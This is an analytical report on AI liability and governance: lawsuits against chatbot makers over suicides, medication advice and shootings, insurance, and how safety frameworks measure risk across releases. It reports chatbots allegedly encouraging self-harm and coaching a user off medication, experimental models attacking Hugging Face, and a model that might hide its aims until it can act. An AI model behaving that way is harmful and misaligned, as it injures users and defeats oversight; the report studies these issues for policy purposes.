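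Gillian Hadfield's *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992) points out that judges learn mostly from the cases that reach them, which are not a fair sample because existing rules influence who takes risks, who gets hurt and who finds it worthwhile to sue. Even a judge who wants efficient rules may therefore choose bad ones. A family that has lost a child has a reason to look for a cause and may find it in chatbot records. Someone who slowly loses touch with friends while using a chatbot probably never calls a lawyer, so courts could develop sensible rules for crises and none for gradual harm.

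Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer reached a more hopeful conclusion in *The Evolution of Common Law* (2007). In their model, judges are biased and cannot simply ignore a precedent, but they can *distinguish* it by ruling that the new case differs in some important way. For example, one judge might hold a chatbot's maker responsible for dangerous advice, and a later judge might limit that liability to cases where the company knew the user was a minor. The law in the model improves on average, because opposite biases partly cancel out and the rules take more facts into account, but it becomes fully efficient only under special conditions.

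A settlement interrupts the process because it ends a case without setting a precedent. A company that expects many similar lawsuits can settle the ones it would lose and fight the ones it would win. If it settles six out of ten cases because its position is weak and wins the other four at trial, the law reports will contain only its four victories. Rubin's argument works best when both sides care about future cases, but a bereaved family usually has only one case. Campaigning lawyers and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) can partly offset this imbalance because they bring similar cases repeatedly.

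Settlements can still change what a company does. In August 2026 Meta settled claims that its social networks had harmed teenagers. It agreed to pay $18 billion and add protections for children, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Dozens of states had sued Meta nearly three years earlier, in October 2023. The payment equaled roughly one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

### When liability works better than prior regulation

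The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under the threat of lawsuits, a company chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail, whereas a regulator prescribes precautions in advance. Shavell proposed four tests for choosing between the two approaches.

He first asked who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it. If the company does, liability works better, because a regulator might demand the wrong precautions. Liability works badly if the company cannot pay for all the harm, or if victims are unlikely to sue. The last test is administrative cost, which usually favours liability because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to supervise everyone.

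| Shavell's test | A user's suicide | A small loss for each of millions of users | A catastrophe larger than the firm's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | Mainly the developer | The developer, if anyone measures it | Mainly the developer, but very imperfectly |
| Can the developer pay? | Yes | Usually | No |
| Is a lawsuit likely? | Fairly likely, if the family finds the conversations | Unlikely for one person, possible for a group or a state | Possible, but too late to prevent the harm |
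| What does administration cost? | A lot per case, but there are few cases | Too much unless courts combine the claims | Supervision is expensive, but cheap compared with the harm |
| Better tool | Liability, plus basic safety rules | Group lawsuits or regulation | Regulation before release |

A fault that costs ten million people $20 each does $200 million of damage. If one in a thousand sues and recovers the $20, the developer pays only $200,000. A *class action*, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, could recover the rest. But chatbots make class actions harder because each user has a different conversation, and a judge may decide that the claims have too little in common. Attorneys general can often avoid this problem by seeking penalties for misleading the public, without proving each customer's loss.

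The last column involves what economists call the *judgment-proof* problem. A safety measure that halved a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage would be worth $2.5 billion to society. But a company worth $1.3 trillion, like Anthropic in November 2026, cannot lose more than that, so the measure would be worth at most $650 million to its owners. If it cost $1 billion, they would have no financial reason to pay for it, however reliably courts enforced the law.

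*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) adds that some AI disasters could exceed any single country's capacity to respond or compensate. Even a minor injury can be hard to take to court when the developer is abroad. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal, but did not.

Shavell concluded that society often needs both tools. The first AI injury cases mostly belong in the left-hand column of the table, where liability should work best.

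### The first injury cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the Character.AI app, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son Sewell had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge declined at that early stage to treat the chatbot's answers as constitutionally protected speech, and she let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product.

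Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. They settled before any appeal court could decide whether a chatbot's answers count as protected speech, and the judge's order does not bind other courts. But developers know that one judge was willing to send such a case to trial.

Around the time Garcia filed her suit, Character Technologies announced a pop-up message directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. It introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024, and in November 2025 it banned under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban came 13 months after the suit and 21 months after Sewell's death. The company attributed it to news reports and questions from regulators. By then, other families had sued, and the Federal Trade Commission, which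 enforces American consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry. Garcia's suit contributed to the publicity, but nobody can show that it alone caused the ban.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

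On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published plans for parental controls. It launched them 34 days later, on 29 September, and said the work had already been under way. That may well be true, since such a feature is hard to design, build and test in a month. But given the dates, the suit very probably affected at least the timing. Meta also announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025. Perhaps the cases against its rivals prompted this, or perhaps companies would have taken these steps anyway under pressure from regulators and the press.

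The problem described in the Raine case continued after the lawsuit. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, nearly seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' claim that he had asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before his death, and that nobody warned them. The controls can alert parents to signs of serious distress, but only if they have linked their account to their child's. His family wants OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until someone independent has verified that it is safe for them.

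### Cases about delusions, medicine and violence

In November 2025, families filed four more wrongful-death suits against OpenAI (Hindustan Times). The suits may have made it easier for the company to retire GPT-4o three months later, but there is no public evidence that they caused the decision.

The order of events is clearer in the case of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy. She died on 12 February 2026, one day before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Her parents allege that the model drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (Black Enterprise, 2026) reports that they sued on 27 October, more than eight months after the withdrawal. Their suit therefore cannot explain why OpenAI removed the model.

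OpenAI's public rules for its models do not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less force to the guidance on medical advice. The Wans' lawyers say this proves that the company knew how to build a strict limit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If a court agrees, the case could affect later models too, because OpenAI might have to justify how it ranks its rules. Companies could also respond by publishing less about their rules.

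Other cases concern people attacked by ChatGPT users. In August 2025 a man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself, and a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT had worsened his mental illness and encouraged him. Field (2026), in *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting*, reports that teachers, staff and students filed 30 suits in one day over a shooting in February 2026. OpenAI has asked a judge to dismiss claims over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

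These cases matter most for externalities, because a court is one of the few places where people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot can make the developer pay. If judges accept OpenAI's argument, those people will mostly lose that option.

### The states sue

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe while it harmed children and other vulnerable people. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. This could speed up legal selection, because later judges can compare several answers to the same question. OpenAI sells much the same product everywhere, so the strictest ruling might set the standard for all nine states.

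The eight states want civil penalties, the profits that OpenAI made from those it harmed, and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), they also want OpenAI to stop developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. Deciding when a company has met that condition would be a large step for a consumer protection court.

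OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, two months after Florida sued and two months before the other states did. Arab News reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested it and found that some protections did not work as intended.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has filed a case against OpenAI over its experimental models' attack on Hugging Face. He accuses the company of testing dangerous technology without adequate safeguards, and counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that all the leading laboratories face the same problem, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*. Unlike most of the other cases, this one concerns what a developer does before releasing a model.

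By early December 2026 the claims in the state cases were still allegations. Three lawyers observe in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) that the eight attorneys general did not wait for federal AI rules.

| Case | Date of suit | Outcome by December 2026 | Product change | Time from suit to change | Did the suit cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
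| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Settlement in January 2026 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | 13 months | Probably in part |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | No known verdict | Parental controls | 34 days | Probably affected the timing |
| Four wrongful-death suits against OpenAI | November 2025 | No known verdict | Withdrawal of GPT-4o | 3 months | No public evidence |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | Undecided | ChatGPT for teenagers | 2 months | Possible, but unproven |
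| Eight states v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Undecided | None known | – | – |
| Wan v. OpenAI | October 2026 | Undecided | GPT-4o was already gone | – | No |

Companies made every change in the table before a jury had decided anything, so the suits seem to have worked, where they worked at all, through publicity and the fear of a large judgment. This pressure works much faster than the process Rubin and Priest described, but a company that acts out of fear can relax its safeguards when attention moves elsewhere, and its rivals do not have to copy them.

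### Where jurors put the blame

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case shifts responsibility to the user. To test whether jurors might do something similar, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases, including a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and a harmful weight-loss plan. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. They then divided it again without the AI, because the law does not treat an AI as a person who can be at fault.

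About 36 percent of the participants had blamed the AI. In 27 to 73 percent of those cases, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame then moved to the victim or the user. The shift matters most in the few states that apply *contributory negligence*, a rule that denies compensation to any victim who is even slightly at fault. If a juror moves 5 percentage points of blame onto a victim with a $100,000 injury, the victim receives nothing in those states but still receives $95,000 in most others.

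When blame shifts to the user, victims may also receive less compensation, because the user may have no money. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect the full amount from a company that deployed AI carelessly, even if others share the fault. Participants in their study judged short written cases without lawyers or group deliberation, so real juries may behave differently. Still, the study suggests one way developers could pay for less harm than their products cause.

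### Proposals to make tort law reach larger risks

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to build on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. He prefers it to strict liability because AI developers capture only part of the benefits they create. If they had to pay for every injury, however careful they were, they might abandon uses that do more good than harm.

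Negligence can be hard to prove, however. A family can show what a chatbot said but may be unable to identify which engineering decision was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes a *malfunction doctrine* for such cases. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. When a model behaves like a serious human wrongdoer, he would also let people claim for some financial and emotional injuries that negligence law often excludes.

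He doubts that better rules would be enough, because the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for risks. A company that investigates a danger creates records that a victim's lawyer may later use to prove it knew about the danger. The eight states already cite OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face attack in their complaints. An executive who reads those complaints could conclude that disclosing less would have been safer.

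Sharkey takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that lawsuits bring information to light, as when injured patients reveal dangers that a drug's original trials missed. The two views can be reconciled, because lawsuits are good at extracting facts a company already has but can make it reluctant to collect new ones. Drug makers cannot avoid the first round of research, because the FDA requires trials before approval. AI developers face no equally strict requirement in the United States, so Ramakrishnan's warning applies more strongly to them. Both scholars want to combine liability with regulation before release.

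Sharkey also discusses a Supreme Court case which held that a turbine manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. By analogy, she suggests, the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards once it learns that people are fine-tuning it to produce abusive pictures. If so, a developer that cannot recall its published weights would still have to pay for some of what people do with them, which would give it a reason to think harder before publishing.

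None of this solves the judgment-proof problem. To address it, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers pay extra, as *punitive damages*, when a small accident shows that they risked a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage from the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost through the small accidents alone, courts would have to add $10 billion to each award.

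The idea is clever because it makes the developer pay while the developer still exists. But it works only if there are small accidents that resemble the disaster and that the same precautions would prevent. If a dangerous model hides its aims until it can achieve them, there may be no such accident. Another obstacle is constitutional. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and in the example they are a hundred times the compensation. Weil would also make risky developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer has to consider the danger beforehand.

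### Putting a price on unchecked work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make insurance central to the economics of AI. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling quickly, while the cost of checking the result is falling much more slowly because people have to do the checking. Firms then find it profitable to use unchecked work, keeping the gains while others bear part of the risk.

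An invented example shows how a price on liability could change this. An AI agent does a job worth $10 to a firm and costs $1 to run. One job in a thousand goes wrong and does $50,000 of damage to other people, an average of $50 per job. A human check that catches every mistake costs $20.

If the firm pays for none of the damage, it skips the check and earns $9 per job. If it expects to pay for only 15 percent of the damage, it still skips the check and earns $1.50, so partial liability does not always reduce the harm. If it pays for all of the damage, the job loses money with or without the check, so the firm stops. It will start again once someone develops a check that costs $5, because it can then earn $4 safely.

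Catalini and colleagues expect this to lead to a business they call "Liability-as-a-Service", in which companies would sell AI work together with a guarantee. The companies best at checking the work could offer the cheapest guarantees, which would make safety profitable. Catalini and colleagues want policymakers to support this with public investment in checking and with liability rules that make firms pay for rare disasters.

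This works only if somebody knows the one-in-a-thousand figure. If checking is too expensive for the firm, it is probably too expensive for the insurer as well, and the insurer has to guess the premium. A second AI could check the first, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share the same blind spots. Priced liability should work well for errors that are frequent and easy to recognise, such as wrong invoices. It will be least reliable for rare failures in long, complicated tasks, where Catalini and colleagues expect the most unchecked work.

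### What insurers exclude and cover

In January 2026, new standard clauses became available in the United States that let insurers exclude injuries caused by generative AI from general business policies. Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the industry, wrote the clauses. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader clause that excludes almost any claim connected with AI from policies covering directors and professional mistakes.

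Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a chatbot or other tool performs worse than promised. Tran considers such losses fairly easy to insure because the victim is known and the damage is measurable. An insurer can also test a model before covering it and charge more if it does badly. This gives the customer a reason to choose a safer model before anyone gets hurt.

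Developers themselves are harder to insure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much smaller. Even $300 million would pay for only a fraction of a settlement like Meta's.

One reason is that customers of the same developer can all suffer the same failure at once. Consider an insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, and very rarely more than $130 million. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average is the same, but the insurer needs about a hundred times as much in reserves in the second case.

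Insurers also set prices from past claims, but AI models change quickly. An insurer that waited for a verdict in the Wan case to estimate the risk would learn about a model its customers could no longer use in ChatGPT.

Tran looks to nuclear power for ways to insure larger harms. In the United States, each reactor's owner buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors have to contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. This gives every owner a reason to care about the safety of the others. A similar fund could give AI developers a reason to report a rival's carelessness, but only a handful of companies would pay into it, compared with the owners of more than 90 reactors. In return for joining the nuclear fund, owners also got a legal limit on their liability, equal to what the fund contains. Congress has to decide who pays for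 damage above that limit.

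## How developers and regulators measure each new release

Before a release, developers often estimate only the marginal risk, which is the risk the new model adds relative to a baseline. This can look large or small depending on the baseline they choose. An insurer that covered a developer against disasters would need to know the total risk posed by the developer's products.

Suppose a developer releases ten models in a row, each 5 percent riskier than the one before, and holds back any model more than 10 percent riskier than its predecessor. All ten pass, but the last is 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63, times as risky as the original model. If the developer had compared every model with the original, it would have held back the second, which is 10.25 percent riskier.

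The next table compares the tenth release with four baselines. It sets the risk in a world without AI at 100 and the risk with the developer's 2023 model, where the series starts, at 120.

| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Extra risk of the tenth release |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 95% |
| A fixed past year (2023) | 120 | 63% |
| The developer's previous model | 186 | 5% |
| A competitor's current model | 190 | 3% |

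Small steps are also harder to detect. Suppose testers count how often a model completes a dangerous task, and the starting model succeeds in 20 percent of attempts. They would need about 25,000 attempts with each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 21 percent. If each release raises the rate by the same proportion, the tenth succeeds in about 33 percent of attempts, and testers would need only about 190 attempts with each model to distinguish it from the starting model. A developer that keeps its old models can therefore detect the combined effect of ten steps with far fewer attempts than the effect of one.

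### The case for a moving baseline

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate the total risk, but researchers can compare two models by giving them the same test.

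The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes problems with a fixed baseline. The forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns that developers who hold themselves to a fixed standard could fall behind others who do not. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If someone published a simple recipe for a toxin in 2025, a model that repeated it in 2026 would add little danger, though it would look dangerous against a 2023 baseline.

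But the forum warns that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many models each add a small amount of risk and the increases compound. A reckless company can make this worse by releasing a dangerous model, because every other developer's next model then looks safer by comparison.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline assumes, for example, only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently state which they used. They want developers to name the baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, but they do not ask them to abandon the moving, post-AI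 baseline.

The forum suggests that developers could promise to keep their safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones. This would stop one company from falling behind the rest, but it would not stop all of them from getting worse together. Williams and colleagues mention a stricter version used by European transport regulators, which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A rule that allows no increase in danger cannot produce the 63 percent in the example. It still depends on accurate tests and a safe starting point, as the history of approving medical devices by comparison with existing ones shows.

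### What companies say about their competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe how developers will handle severe risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication.

| Company | Role of other models in its framework, October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones |
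| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards in the same situation, under several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security if similar public models had weaker security |
| Meta | A model was critical only if an attack would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including open models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and tools, which might include other models |

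Taken literally, Meta's test would treat neither model as critical if two companies each released one that made the same attack possible, because attackers could always use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their reasons in any detail. Anthropic argued that if another developer had already released a dangerous model without good safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI made a similar point but added that it would have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

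If every company followed that last condition, two of them could not keep undercutting each other, because the one with the weaker safeguards would not be allowed to weaken them further. But if one company ignored it and its safeguards fell from 50 to 20 on some scale, the others could still lower theirs to 21.

Comparison with competitors can also hide how fast the risk from a company's models is growing. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each new model is 5 percent riskier than the other company's latest. Each company's new model is then 10.25 percent riskier than its own previous one. Both companies would exceed a 10 percent limit measured against their own previous models, but not one measured against their competitor's latest model.

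### GovAI's objections

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons accurately. A company would have to judge a rival's model from outside, and even judging its own can be hard. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not determine whether the model needed them. Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and often lack good ways to measure their own.

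Even a perfect comparison would not prove that weaker safeguards are harmless. If terrorists can already get help from one model, a second adds no risk only if they know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues think terrorists probably would gain from using both, because models have different strengths.

The number of accidents depends on the number of users. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to 10 million people, and a company with another 10 million users lowers its safeguards to match, twice as many people are exposed. The chance of losing control of a model also rises with the number of models that carry this risk. If two models each carry an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of losing control of at least one is 1.99 percent, even though neither developer is worse than the other.

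Williams and colleagues also point to a legal risk. They imagine a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two was enough to cause disease. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at its mine, but courts in some countries would still hold all five liable. An AI developer that introduced a safeguard and later removed it because a rival had none would also struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

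These objections are strong against using a competitor's model as the main test, but weaker against considering competitors at all. If a powerful model with no safeguards is free to download, an expensive filter on a similar model may do little good. OpenAI's conditions fit that case fairly well, provided someone outside the company can check whether they are met.

### How Anthropic's policy has changed

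Companies often change their safety frameworks. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its decision to adopt its own safety measures might depend on whether others adopted them too. It removed that line in September but kept a comparison with the security of other models.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot, on its own, commit to the industry-wide measures. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

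The policy also limits how Anthropic can use the argument about competitors. If the company considers the industry's total risk high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the decision. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can decide.

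In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first. The complaint is fair about the overall direction, although the 2025 version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in a similar situation. In a follow-up, Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can rewrite it whenever it likes. He thought the regular reports and the approvals by senior people mattered most.

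Anthropic published five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Anthropic has to record how each version differs from the one before, so outsiders can follow the changes. But to see how far the policy has moved since 2023, they have to add up the changes from every version.

### When a developer has to test again

A developer that updates its models constantly cannot run every test each time, so it needs a rule for when to repeat the full set. To count cumulative change, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to receive such an assessment. That meant either a fourfold rise in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute converts performance gains into the extra computing power that would have produced them,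 so it includes gains from better algorithms.

This rule catches gradual increases because it compares each model with the last one that had a full assessment. Suppose each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The fourth model after a full assessment would have 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, times as much as the assessed model. That exceeds the threshold of four, so Anthropic would have to test it. If the rule compared each model with its immediate predecessor, the increase would always be 1.5 times and would never trigger a test.

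Anthropic measured fine-tuning in six-month periods because it had no good way to measure the combined effect of the improvements. Six months is a crude measure, but a developer cannot avoid it by splitting a large change into small ones.

The interval was originally three months. In the policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it once finished its tests three days late and says it chose six months to avoid rushed work. The 2023 policy also called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from a dangerous level. In principle, a model that passed could grow fourfold before the next tests without reaching that level. Anthropic dropped the margin in 2024 because it could not predict a model's progress that precisely, and used informal forecasts instead.

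Version 3.4 has no fourfold rule. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly released models and on internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. In each report, it must estimate the absolute risk that remains from each kind of threat after its safeguards, and list important changes to those safeguards since the last report. Between reports, it must publish an analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

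This can catch a slow build-up, perhaps better than the old rule, because the report covers total risk and several models together. One footnote keeps a fixed baseline by comparing a model's help with new biological weapons to what people could do using the best AI of 2023. But "significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, so Anthropic has more room to decide that a change is too small to count.

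The comparison also depends on the pace of development. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so it would take about 7.6 months to grow fourfold, and the old rule's six-month limit would come first. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, and the old rule would require Anthropic to test again after 3.8 months. The new rule would allow six months between reports, long enough for a ninefold increase, unless Anthropic decided that a particular model needed its own analysis.

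A report on total risk can still rely on evidence from earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with previous Anthropic models makes hidden, severe misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This is reasonable evidence if the models are similar, but it would be misleading if a larger model behaved quite differently. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations.

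### A threshold crossed by a trend

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for the speed of progress. The company considers it crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve, or seem likely to improve, twice as fast as they did when AI contributed little to research. This baseline therefore does not rise with each new model. In the second case, automated research must also plausibly be responsible for much of the increase and seem likely to cause further acceleration.

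In autumn 2026, METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving came close to the threshold of twice the rate before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times that rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could easily have been above or below two.

On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based its decision on expected future models and "our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the latest model alone showed no clear crossing, while the trend across several models was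 enough for Anthropic to act on.

The warning may still have come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models that existed on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If so, Anthropic took at least 118 days to recognise it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company has admitted that it did not always notice faster progress immediately and might miss it again.

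The threshold also leaves out a gradual shift of research from people to AI. In July, Anthropic clarified that AI could take over much of its research without crossing the threshold, as long as overall progress did not speed up. Suppose capabilities have been rising by 15 points a year. If human research slows until it produces only 5 points and AI supplies the other 10, the total is unchanged. Anthropic argues that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. Even if that is right, the company would have become much more dependent on AI, and its staff might find it harder to check the work.

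Meeting the threshold requires an outside review if Anthropic has removed important information from the public Risk Report, but it does not automatically stop development. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, it must delay development until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong case for safety. In that case, it must wait until its own measures reduce risk at least as much as theirs. It can also choose to pause for other reasons, as it did in November.

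### European rules on updates and modified models

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with *systemic risk*, which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run begins as part of one life cycle. All five of GPT-4o's major updates would therefore belong to the same model, and the provider would have to keep assessing the risk as the changes accumulated.

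The Commission's Code of Practice, published the same month, gives more detail. Developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they follow the law, but Meta refused. Those who sign send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks. They must update the report if something, such as further training or access to new tools, seriously weakens their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. They must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

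The Code has lighter requirements for models that are about as safe as a *safe reference model*, or safer. For instance, the developer may not need independent outside testers. To qualify, a new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, apart from minor differences, and must not create new kinds of danger. The reference model must have been through the full risk assessment or on the market before the Code appeared.

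The second route resembles the old American rule for medical devices, which accepted products from before 1976 as a starting point. The Code is stricter, because a developer cannot use a reference model if the developer has good reason to think that model's risk is unacceptable. But if a model that avoided outside testing can serve as the reference for the next one, small differences could add up over successive releases.

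The EU's treatment of comparisons with competitors is less clear. Williams and colleagues read the Code as allowing developers to consider openly available models when deciding how well to protect their own models from theft, but found no clear answer on whether the same applies to other safety measures.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider with duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Three companies could modify a model one after another, each using 30 percent of the original computing power. Together they would use 90 percent, but none would pass the limit if each counted only its own modification.

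Computing power is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning can remove many of an open model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Giving a model a new system prompt or permission to send email requires no training, so the one-third test never applies to these changes.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other major changes the developer makes to an earlier model, so a developer cannot escape the law by dividing training into stages. If a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then adds two rounds of 3 × 10²⁴, the law covers the resulting model, although no single stage exceeds the limit.

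The reporting rule is looser. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, but the law sets no numerical threshold. A series of small updates will eventually count as a substantial change if the developer compares each one with the last version it reported on, but may never count if it compares each one only with the update before.

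Large developers must also review their frameworks every year and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Anthropic addresses its SB 53 duties in separate documents, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy does not by itself change how it complies with the law.

### Ten small steps under each rule

Suppose a developer makes the ten 5 percent steps from the first example over two years, with no sudden jump in capability. Only some of the rules would require anyone to examine the total change.

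| Rule | What the developer compares or counts | Would it catch the build-up? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent limit on each step | Previous model | No |
| 10 percent limit from a fixed year | Starting model | Yes, at the second release |
| Competitor clause | Rival's model | Not if rivals become riskier at the same pace |
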